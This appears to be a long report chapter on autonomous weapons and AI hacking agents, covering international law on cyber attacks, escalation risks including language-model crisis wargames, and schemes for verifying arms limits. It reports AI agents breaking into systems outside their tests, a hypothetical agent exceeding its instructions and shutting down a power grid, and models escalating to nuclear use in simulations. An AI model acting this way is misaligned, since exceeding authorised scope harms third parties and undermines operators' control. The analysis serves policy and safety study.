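The experts disagreed about whether an operation causes damage if it stops a computer from working without breaking it. Most thought it did if the repair required new physical parts. Some would also count cases where the owner had to reinstall the operating system, and a few would count any loss of function. A majority also held that data is not an "object", so deleting civilian records would not be an attack in itself.

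Governments also disagree about when a cyber operation counts as an attack. Israel requires physical damage, while France also counts operations that stop equipment from working, even temporarily. The ICRC has long argued that disabling a computer can be an attack, because otherwise an army could shut down civilian services without having to follow the rules that protect civilians from attack.

The NotPetya malware of 2017 entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software, spread around the world and made the data on infected machines unusable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, which was already involved in the conflict in eastern Ukraine. Yet most of the hardware survived, so on the narrowest reading of the law, which requires physical damage, NotPetya might not count as an attack, even though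 it was one of the most expensive cyber operations in history.

Autonomy makes the problem worse, because the user may not know which method the software will use. Suppose an army tells an agent to disable the enemy's air-defence computers. The agent could stop a program that technicians can restart in minutes, or corrupt the machines so badly that they need new parts. On the Tallinn majority's view, only the second would be an attack. A careful commander would therefore have to apply the rules on attacks from the start, or bar the agent from using destructive methods.

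The rules also require an attacker to consider harm that spreads, since a military network may share a supplier or a power source with a hospital. For a hacking agent, the equivalent of limiting a munition's flight area would be a list of permitted machines, a time limit and a list of forbidden actions. Agents broke into systems outside their tests in 2026, so a commander could no longer plausibly claim to be unable to foresee that an agent might ignore its list of permitted machines.

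Some rules apply even to operations that do not count as attacks. Parties to a conflict must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, and medical services have special protection.

### Hacking in peacetime

Outside armed conflict, a state that hacks another has no general duty under IHL to verify the target or weigh the harm to civilians, but other rules apply. The UN Charter prohibits the use of force, and the Tallinn experts would count cyber operations as force when their scale and effects resemble those of physical force. A separate rule forbids states from coercing each other on matters each may decide freely, which would cover changing election results.

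Agreement is weaker below that level. The Tallinn experts regard sovereignty as a rule in itself, which a state could break by causing damage on another state's territory without its consent. Britain said in 2018 that it did not accept a specific rule of that kind for cyber operations. International law does not prohibit spying as such, although the method may be illegal. If a government was behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, it broke many countries' criminal laws, but lawyers could argue about whether it broke international law.

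None of these rules requires a person to approve each step. They mainly govern an operation's effects on another state and place hardly any limits on how it is carried out. A government could therefore run a fully autonomous espionage tool in peacetime without breaking any specific rule on autonomy.

A state that is the victim of a wrongful act may respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, but they must be proportionate and aimed at the responsible state. An automatic defence that strikes the apparent source of an attack might hit a hijacked hospital computer in a third country. The Tallinn experts considered that a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state does so at its own risk.

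### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose an intelligence service tells an AI agent to copy files from one foreign ministry. The officers never mention a power company, but the agent finds an easier route through one in another country and shuts down part of the grid on the way.

A state whose officers were running the agent would almost certainly be responsible for its conduct. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility in 2001 that courts and governments often cite. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for officials acting in their official capacity even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The article covers people and institutions, not programs. But since a state is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders, it would be strange if it were not responsible for software its own officers were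 running.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), a volume edited by Rain Liivoja and Ann Väljataga, examines in detail how existing law applies to cyber tools that act alone. The simplest approach is to treat the software as a tool. Lawyers can then consider what the officers who deployed it intended, without having to decide whether the software had any intent of its own.

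For a state to be responsible, the act must be attributable to it and must also break a rule of international law. If an agent shut down a power grid by mistake, that might violate sovereignty, for states that accept such a rule, and could amount to a use of force if the effects were serious enough. It would be harder to call it unlawful intervention, since a state can hardly coerce another by accident. The agent's mistake could therefore affect which rule the state had broken, but would not remove the state's responsibility in general.

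The answer changes if the service hires a private group. Under Article 8 of the same articles, a state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986, in a case brought by Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that the United States would be responsible for a rebel group's abuses only if it had "effective control" of the operations in question. Financing, training and equipping the group was not enough. If a hired group's agent attacked the power company against lawful instructions, the state could argue that it had not controlled that part of the operation. Autonomous tools make this defence more tempting, because the hackers may not have controlled that part either.

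## Could autonomous systems start or widen a conflict?

No one has shown that a war began because a weapon or program acted without orders. But armed forces have only recently begun sending machines that choose their own targets into areas where rivals meet, so the absence of such a war is still weak evidence that these machines are safe. Some of the ways autonomous systems could start or widen a conflict have precedents in real incidents, while others are based on wargames and reasoning. Governments have also shown restraint after drone losses and cyberattacks, which is evidence against the more pessimistic predictions.

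### Machines that react to each other

Suppose two rival states keep armed drones on patrol over the same strait. The first state programs its drones to jam any radar that locks on to them, and the second programs its drones to fire at the source of any jamming. One of the second state's drones locks its radar on to one of the first state's drones to identify it. The first state's drone jams the radar, and the second state's drone fires. Both drones worked as designed, and no officer on either side wanted a fight.

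On a larger scale, this would be the "flash conflict" that Vignard warned of, which CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls a "flash war". The usual comparison is with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, a fund's automatic program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them on to each other. The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day at its lowest point. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices soon recovered most of the sudden loss, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

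*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares autonomous weapons to automated trading and points out that a market crash costs only money. Another difference is that an exchange can stop every trader at once and undo their trades, but nobody has the authority to pause two armed forces. In other respects the analogy exaggerates the danger, because a trading program can act thousands of times a second at almost no cost, while a drone needs minutes to reach its target and soon runs out of munitions. Attacks on computer networks are more like automated trading. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes.

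Competition could push armed forces to use faster machines even if they would rather keep people involved. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre quote Robert Work, who asked while US deputy defence secretary how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines could make faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, explored the problem with a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used the settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put its forces on alert. The systems' speed then led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was one exploratory game, and its designers had to imagine how future weapons would behave,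 so it shows how unintended escalation could happen but not how likely it is. The players' use of the settings is the more interesting result, because it means a government might hand control to its machines during a crisis, when mistakes would be most dangerous.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Even a reliable machine will make mistakes if it has enough chances. Suppose rival machines meet 500 times a day, and in each encounter there is a 0.1% chance of a wrongful engagement, in which a machine fires when it should not. The chance that one encounter passes safely is 0.999. The chance that all 500 do is 0.999 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.61, so the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is:

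1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39, or 39% a day.

The table repeats the sum for lower error rates and for a month of 30 days.

| Chance of error per encounter | At least one in a day | At least one in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 5% | 78% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% | 14% |

These numbers are invented, since no armed force publishes its real ones. The calculation also assumes that an error in one encounter makes an error in the next no more likely, which is doubtful for machines that run the same software. Suppose instead that the drones make no errors on 99 days out of 100, but that on the hundredth, unusual weather gives each encounter a 10% chance of error. The average error rate is still 0.1%. The chance of at least one error on any given day falls from 39% to about 1%, but a bad day now brings around 50 wrongful engagements, which a government could explain away much less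 easily than one.

A wrongful engagement also need not lead to war. At the highest error rate in the table, there would be about 180 wrongful engagements a year. If one in a thousand led to serious fighting, the annual chance of serious fighting would be about 17%. The risk therefore depends at least as much on how governments react to mistakes as on how often machines make them.

### Did anyone order it?

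A government whose ship comes under fire from an autonomous drone has to guess whether the other side's leaders ordered the attack, the drone followed a program that its owners now regret, or it malfunctioned. Horowitz and Scharre note that governments already face this uncertainty with human forces, who do not always do what their leaders want. But a human crew can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard an order that no longer makes sense. A machine carries out its program even in situations that its commanders could not foresee.

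Operators may also be unable to recall an autonomous weapon. A drone that keeps operating after jamming cuts its communications link cannot receive news of a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that negotiators had signed a peace treaty. The delay is short for a munition that stays in the air for an hour or two, but mines and malicious software can stay active for years.

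Doubt can also help keep the peace, because both governments can use it as an excuse to do nothing. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction, and it later dismissed three officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation but did not retaliate, although both countries have nuclear weapons and a long history of war. Restraint was easier because the missile carried no warhead, killed nobody and landed at a fairly quiet time. During a crisis, a government would find it much harder to believe that a similar launch was an accident.

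### Do drones make force too cheap?

Leaders who risk no soldiers may use force more readily. Horowitz and Scharre think AI could make policymakers more willing to take risks, or less willing if they see AI systems as especially dangerous.

Incidents suggest uncrewed aircraft make clashes more frequent but less serious. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian commander said his forces had spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then called them off, saying that about 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military systems instead. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the Reaper crashed. The United States protested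 and kept flying drones in the region.

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this pattern with national security professionals. They responded more mildly when the other side shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft.

One exception came in February 2018, when Israel shot down an Iranian drone in its airspace and then bombed the drone's control post in Syria. Syrian air defences brought down an Israeli jet during that raid, and Israel then attacked a wider set of Syrian and Iranian targets. The escalation grew from Israel's response to the drone, and it became serious once pilots were in danger.

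All of these cases involved the loss of a drone that had a human operator. Governments can respond more forcefully when a drone kills people. In January 2024 an attack drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The restraint after drone losses is therefore good evidence that governments will tolerate losing machines, but it is little evidence of how they would react if an autonomous weapon killed their citizens by mistake.

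This tolerance may also weaken deterrence. RAND's wargame suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an attack on a crew commits its government to respond. If a state replaces its border patrols with drones, its rival might test the border more often.

### Code that spreads, and spies who look like attackers

An intrusion can widen a conflict by reaching victims nobody meant to attack. The NotPetya malware, aimed at Ukraine in 2017, halted work at the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and many other firms, and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. An operation in a war between two countries had harmed companies in several NATO states, any of which might have called it an attack.

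NotPetya followed fixed rules. An AI agent could be safer because its operators can tell it to stay inside certain networks, but in 2026 agents broke into systems outside their tests. An agent could pass through a neutral country's computers to reach its target, and that country might discover only that a foreign military had broken in.

A victim of spying cannot easily tell it from preparation for an attack, because an intruder who can copy the files on a power company's computers can often delete them too. The political scientist Ben Buchanan called this the "cybersecurity dilemma" in a book of that name. States break into each other's networks early because gaining access takes time. They sometimes do so for purely defensive reasons, but a victim who discovers the intruder is still alarmed.

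In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Since 2023, American agencies have reported a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, inside the networks of American power, water and transport operators. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing for sabotage in a future crisis, partly because the operators had little worth spying on. China denies involvement.

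Autonomous tools will probably make such misreadings more common. An agent told to gather information may collect passwords and take over machines that it does not need but might use later. An intelligence service that can run hundreds of agents can enter hundreds of networks in the same week, and a defender who finds all the intrusions at once might reasonably conclude that an attack is about to begin.

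This mistake would be most dangerous in a network that serves nuclear forces. James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy specialist, explained why in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Nuclear powers use some of the same satellites, radars and communication links for both nuclear and conventional operations. An American early-warning satellite, for example, can detect the launch of a conventional missile as well as a nuclear one. An enemy in a conventional war would have good reason to break into such a system to protect its own missiles. The United States might mistake the intrusion for an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike.

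A person planning such an intrusion might know which systems to leave alone, but an agent looking for the easiest route through a military network may not, and it may be unable to tell from the machines' labels. No AI agent is publicly known to have entered a nuclear command network, and the most important of these systems are strongly protected. But the consequences would be so serious that even a low probability is worrying.

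### Why have cyberattacks led to so little retaliation?

Governments have rarely answered hacking with military force. NotPetya is the best example. It caused enormous damage, and the United States, which blamed Russia, responded with sanctions in 2018 and criminal charges against six Russian officers in 2020. The exception people usually cite is Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire that weekend.

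Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider looked for an explanation in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). They described attacks on the United States to members of the American public, varying the means but keeping the damage the same. People were less willing to retaliate with force when the attack came through a computer. Kreps and Schneider concluded that there is a "firebreak" between hacking and physical force, a threshold that people are reluctant to cross.

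This is strong evidence against the idea that one bad intrusion would start a war, particularly as it agrees with what governments have done. The evidence is limited because the public does not make these decisions and few real cyberattacks have directly killed anyone. An attack that caused deaths in hospitals might remove the firebreak. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that AI could make this kind of conflict cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect if defences do not keep up. Governments may stop tolerating serious intrusions if they happen every day rather than every few months.

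RAND research for the US Air Force on technology in general similarly found that a single technology typically enables deterrence to fail but is not the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older sources of conflict. An intrusion that disabled a country's radars while rival drones were patrolling its coast would worry its generals far more than either event alone.

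### Language models in simulated crises

Since 2024 researchers have also put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. Unlike autonomous weapons, these models only select options from a list or write advice, and in a real government people would have to act on that advice before any missile was launched. The experiments concern the narrower risk that leaders in a hurry will rely on a machine that recommends escalation.

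The discussion draws mostly on three experiments: *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

| | Rivera and colleagues | Lamparth and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Eight fictional nations; some runs begin after an invasion or a cyberattack | American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan | Two fictional nuclear powers in seven kinds of crisis |
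| Players | One model plays all eight nations | Teams of human experts and, separately, models imitating such teams | Models play each other or a copy of themselves |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Size | 10 runs of 14 turns for each model and scenario | 214 people in 48 teams; 80 simulated games per set-up | 21 games, 329 turns |

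Rivera and colleagues scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike, and averaged the scores for each turn. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a significant de-escalation over the 14 turns. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the ordinary models. Its average score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but about 7% of actions by the raw version of GPT-4, which had no safety training, were nuclear.

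The descriptions gave some nations conflicting goals, so even the "neutral" scenario contained reasons to fight. Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept. Its models date from 2023 and are now of historical interest, but the difference between the raw and the trained GPT-4 is still a useful warning about models whose users have removed the safeguards.

Lamparth and colleagues' game is closer to the subject of autonomous weapons. In the first move, the players advised the US president on rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. By the second move, the president had used the weapon, and it had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. About 65% of the human teams that had been conciliatory in the first move chose aggressive actions in the second. Every team faced the misfire, so the game cannot show how much of that aggression the misfire caused.

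The models matched the human teams on 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions, depending on the model. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the two newer models to fire at Chinese vessels. The models' answers hardly changed when the researchers described all the players as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths", which would make them poor stand-ins for real advisers. Lamparth and colleagues' results on aggression were mixed, and all three models were also more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* later simplified these results by stating that military AI consistently recommends more aggressive actions than human strategists.

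Payne used newer models and a more elaborate game. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. He reports that 95% of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of smaller nuclear weapons on the battlefield. That figure seems to count any action at or above that level, and some of the higher ones are threats, so the share of games with actual nuclear strikes may be lower. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Deadlines had a large effect. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit.

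The game also included accidents, in which the software replaced a player's action with a more extreme one without telling the opponent. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and an accident raised it to all-out nuclear war. A random error that both sides could survive during a diplomatic quarrel is catastrophic when they are already close to the highest level of escalation.

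League and Dawson, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of such games cause much of the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a border crisis between two nuclear powers in which AI players wrote their own moves and set their own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves made the difference.

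The way researchers ask the question can also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) presented the choice as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear launch. Launching was the winning move in the game, so a model that launches may only be trying to win.

Restraint can also be risky. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan war game in which an AI-run American team signalled that it wanted to avoid confrontation, and the people playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held island groups. They backed down in another game against a human-run American team that seemed readier to fight. The people playing China were Americans, and two games are weak evidence, but a model trained always to calm things down could also be a bad adviser.

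Together, the experiments are a good reason not to let a language model manage a crisis. They cannot show how likely a real crisis would be to escalate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no method yet exists to verify that an advanced model will not escalate one.

### Rules for machines that meet

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their warships and set up regular consultations. The new agreement could set a minimum distance between autonomous craft, require states to announce deployments in disputed areas, and provide a hotline for incidents. It would be a confidence-building measure, meant to prevent wars that neither side wants without limiting how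 many weapons either has.

The main advantage of a rule requiring drones to keep their distance is that outsiders could check compliance by watching the drones, whose code they cannot see. States might also adopt a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous craft fire only after being fired upon. If both sides had followed it, the drones over the strait at the start of this section would not have exchanged shots. The rule would not help if a machine mistook a flare or a collision for an attack.

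There are reasons to doubt that an incidents agreement would work. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents between them continued. States also drop such rules when the rules get in the way of winning. In the First World War, submarines that followed the old rules on stopping merchant ships exposed themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. An incidents agreement would therefore be most useful in peacetime and early in a crisis.

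The idea is cheap but has received little attention. The charity adviser Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. One participant in the resulting workshop believed that attendees spent more hours on the subject that day than everyone had spent on it before. CNAS then published *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), on uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

### Would a pause help?

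The five-second halt in 2010 suggests that delays could also be built into weapons and cyber defences. A state could let its machines block an attack immediately, since a ship's gun has only seconds to stop a missile, but require a person's approval before they strike back at the source. Software could likewise cut off an infected computer at once but wait for approval before attacking anyone else's. This would prevent machines on opposing sides from setting off a chain of counterattacks without human approval.

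But an enemy who knows about the delay can plan around it, for example by destroying the launchers in the first wave. A commander who fears this will want to shorten the delay, and in a crisis both sides would feel that pressure. Delays are easiest to justify when waiting does little harm, as with retaliation for an intrusion or for a shot at an empty drone. A delay of a few seconds would be too short, because a person needs time to find out what happened.

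### Who decides on nuclear weapons?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites this as a sign that even the United States and China share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

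The promise is easy to keep because hardly any leader wants to hand this decision to a machine. But Horowitz and Scharre note that a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one, called Perimeter. Such a system could make a leader less tempted to launch on an uncertain warning, because retaliation would follow anyway. It could also start a nuclear war through a fault, with nobody able to stop it.

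They also suggest banning uncrewed nuclear-armed aircraft and submarines. Their proposal covers craft that can return to base, so it would arguably miss Russia's Status-6, the weapon that best fits the worry. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) describes Status-6 as a nuclear-armed underwater drone designed to cross an ocean by itself on a one-way trip.

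The larger gap in these commitments is the information behind the final decision, which they barely address. RAND pointed out that an AI with no connection to the launchers could still advise people on escalation, and that an enemy might hack it or feed it false data. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. A future officer might have only a few minutes to find the flaw in a confident AI assessment that combines dozens of sources. A person would still make the decision, as the leaders promised, but might have no good basis for rejecting the AI's assessment.

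## Could anyone check that limits are being kept?

Inspectors can count and measure a state's drones, but nobody has a reliable way to show in advance that a drone cannot attack by itself. The most detailed proposal is to check attacks afterwards, using records that the attacker cannot secretly alter. Limits on hacking are harder to verify, because a state's exploits lose much of their value once it shows them to a rival.

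### The same drone with different software

Arms inspectors usually look for objects such as missiles, which take months to build and are hard to hide in large numbers. Autonomy is harder to see because a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*. Inspectors can see a drone's camera and computer, but a remotely piloted drone may carry both. An autonomous drone may differ only in having software that lets it attack without a person's command.

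Armed forces would find it much too intrusive to let inspectors read their software, according to the physicist Jürgen Altmann in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). Even if they agreed, they could upload a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

The working characterization that governments agreed on in September 2026 makes verification even harder. It covers any system that can attack by itself, so an inspector would have to show that the software contains no such mode. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, considered that virtually impossible. The characterization also excludes attacks on a specific target that a person has chosen, and inspecting a drone cannot reveal what orders its crew will receive.

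### What inspecting 59 drones can prove

Suppose a treaty bans an autonomous attack mode, and a state has secretly installed it on 5% of a very large fleet. Inspectors pick drones at random. Each has a 95% chance of being clean, so the chance that 59 in a row are clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times, or about 0.05. The chance of finding at least one violator is therefore:

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

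The table shows how many drones they would need to inspect for the same assurance if the share of violators were different.

| Share of the fleet that breaks the rule | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding a violator |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The size of the fleet hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But the inspectors must be free to choose any drone, and they must recognise the banned mode when they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, 59 inspections give them a 78% chance of detecting it instead of 95%.

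The more serious problem is that the calculated chance of finding a violation applies only to the day of the inspection. A state can delete the banned mode from every drone before the inspectors arrive, so they would find no violations even if they checked the whole fleet. That night, the state can send the mode back to all its drones. It could not do the same with banned missiles, because it could not build a thousand of them overnight.

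Surprise inspections would help only if inspectors could arrive before the state could delete a file. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might one day monitor the software continuously or build the limits into the hardware. Until then, they consider inspections a weak solution. But continuous monitoring would require putting a foreign device in a weapon, and commanders would worry that it could reveal the weapon's position.

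### Sealing the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way around the problem. They belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that campaigns for limits on such weapons. Under their treaty, a person would have to select every target and decide on every attack, with a narrow exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells. A state would have to prove that a drone had not attacked alone, rather than that it was unable to.

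The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. The scheme has six steps:

1. The state registers its remotely operated weapons with an international treaty body. It fits a "glass box" to each control station and each weapon. The name refers to the fact that the box's hardware and software are public.
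2. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state keeps this record.
3. The station's glass box stores a hash of the record together with the time of the command to attack.
4. The station sends the hash and the time to the glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
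5. Inspectors regularly check the boxes and collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the attacks.
6. If someone questions an attack, the treaty body asks for the original record, calculates its hash again and compares the two.

Suppose a drone destroys a bus at 10:04:07, and eight months later the treaty body asks for the record. The station's box shows a command at 10:03:52, early enough to have caused the strike. The drone's box contains the same code, so the drone and the station were in contact. If the state has cut two seconds from the video, the hashes will not match. Altmann suggests a delay of months, but not much more than a year, so that the record is no longer useful to an enemy.

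This scheme makes the sampling calculation useful again, because a state cannot change an attack that has already happened. If 5% of a state's sealed records showed no proper human command, the treaty body could request 59 at random and have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Altmann would also allow requests based on suspicion, for instance when weapons reacted faster than a person could, or when a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have controlled.

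### Ways to defeat the scheme

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the glass box sealed it, but the record could have been misleading from the start. A state could feed false video into the system, or tell an operator to press a button whenever the software proposed a target. The video would at least show how long the operator took and what was on the screen. Investigators have no such evidence in the dispute over how carefully Israeli officers reviewed the names that Lavender proposed.

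A weapon with no glass box leaves no code, so the treaty body would have to learn about the attack from other sources, such as wreckage, witnesses or video posted online. It would then have to show which state launched the weapon and that the state had failed to register it.

Jamming is a harder problem. Many attack drones destroy themselves when they hit, so Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station just before the attack. But armies want autonomy most where jamming cuts that link. A missing record could mean either that the drone chose its own target or that a person chose it just before the signal failed.

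Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons. That is plausible for a large aircraft that returns to base, but much less so for the small, disposable drones that Ukraine builds by the million.

A state could also refuse to hand over a record. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, and that inspectors could presume a refusing state has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would be fair only if records rarely went missing for innocent reasons, which is doubtful in a war with heavy jamming.

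In a separate article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann proposed combining the records with national intelligence and routine inspections of laboratories, factories and bases. They thought no state would then risk cheating for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The benefits are less hypothetical now, although most of the measured gains in Ukraine come from software that steers towards a target a person has chosen. They also argued in their 2013 paper that a state could hardly hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. But a state at war can test them on its enemy, as one Ukrainian analyst believes Russia is doing over Kyiv.

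The scheme is still worth developing because armed forces already record most of what it requires. Altmann acknowledges that it needs research and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. He suggests that states could try it voluntarily before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes.

Governments would also have to adapt it to the rules they are discussing. The Geneva texts allow a weapon to choose its own targets within limits, so the boxes could seal a record of the search area, time limit and target types that the crew set before launch, rather than a human command for each target. Investigators could then compare that record with where and when the weapon struck.

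### Limits that outsiders can see

States could also limit things that other governments can observe for themselves. Scharre and Lamberth suggest restricting physical features, such as size, endurance and payload, or how the machines behave. The United States and the Soviet Union took a similar approach during the Cold War. They cared most about nuclear warheads, but several of their treaties limited whole classes of missile because missiles were easier to check.

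| Limit | How outsiders could check it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of armed drones | Satellite images and visits to bases | Small drones, which fit in any warehouse |
| Size, payload or range | Measurements during visits; watching exercises | A larger battery or fuel tank fitted later |
| Types of target | Damage and wreckage after attacks | Whether the weapon chose what it hit or missed something else |
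| Area of use | Radar tracks and the places where weapons land | Who chose the target within the area |
| Distance from other craft | The other side's own sensors | A new program installed before the next encounter |

A limit on where autonomous weapons may be used works only if it also covers piloted drones. If a treaty banned only autonomous weapons from cities, a state whose drone hit an apartment block could claim that a pilot had been flying it, and the wreckage would rarely prove otherwise. A ban on all attack drones in cities would remove that defense, because the wreckage alone would show a violation.

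Limits broad enough to check can also ban weapons that armies rely on. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of states that fear swarms of small drones built to kill people. A ban on only the "smart" ones would be hard to check, so the states could ban all small armed drones. Ukraine, which relies on piloted drones to hold off a larger army, would be unlikely to agree. Gubrud and Altmann noted in 2013 that a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be straightforward to verify, since most of them have no room for a crew. By 2024 about 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann thought it was too late for such a ban.

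Limits on having a weapon have also worked better in the past than limits on using it. Scharre and Lamberth found that states mostly kept to complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and exploding bullets, but broke rules that allowed submarines and bombers to attack only some targets, because those rules proved impractical in war. Limits on target types and areas are rules of this second kind. Limits on numbers and range would be a safer choice for a treaty, at least for large drones. They would reduce the harm that autonomous weapons could do, but would not reveal which weapons were autonomous.

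### Inspections, reports or neither

Existing treaties differ greatly in how they check compliance.

| Treaty | How compliance is checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | States declare their stocks and plants, and a permanent organisation inspects them | By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, but Syria had used gas after joining |
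| Mine ban treaty (1997) | States report every year on their stocks and how many mines they have destroyed | States destroyed tens of millions of mines; five European countries left in 2025 and 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The treaty requires neither inspections nor regular reports; states can complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining |

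Chemical weapons inspectors can look for the particular ingredients and equipment a weapons plant needs, and samples can show what it made. But an attack mode deleted from a drone's software may leave no trace.

The mine ban works without routine inspections partly because almost any anti-personnel mine in an army's stores is a violation, however the army means to use it. Campaigners and local people can report mines they find. Gubrud and Altmann describe the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a publication by non-governmental organisations, as the treaty's independent verification mechanism in practice. The European countries that wanted mines again withdrew from the treaty openly, which gave their neighbours more warning than secret cheating would have.

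The problems of verifying limits on autonomous weapons are most like those for biological weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* attributes the failure to verify the Biological Weapons Convention to three things: research involves both governments and private companies, the skills have spread around the world, and the same work has peaceful and military uses. All three apply to military AI, which is also hard to verify because software is intangible and changes quickly.

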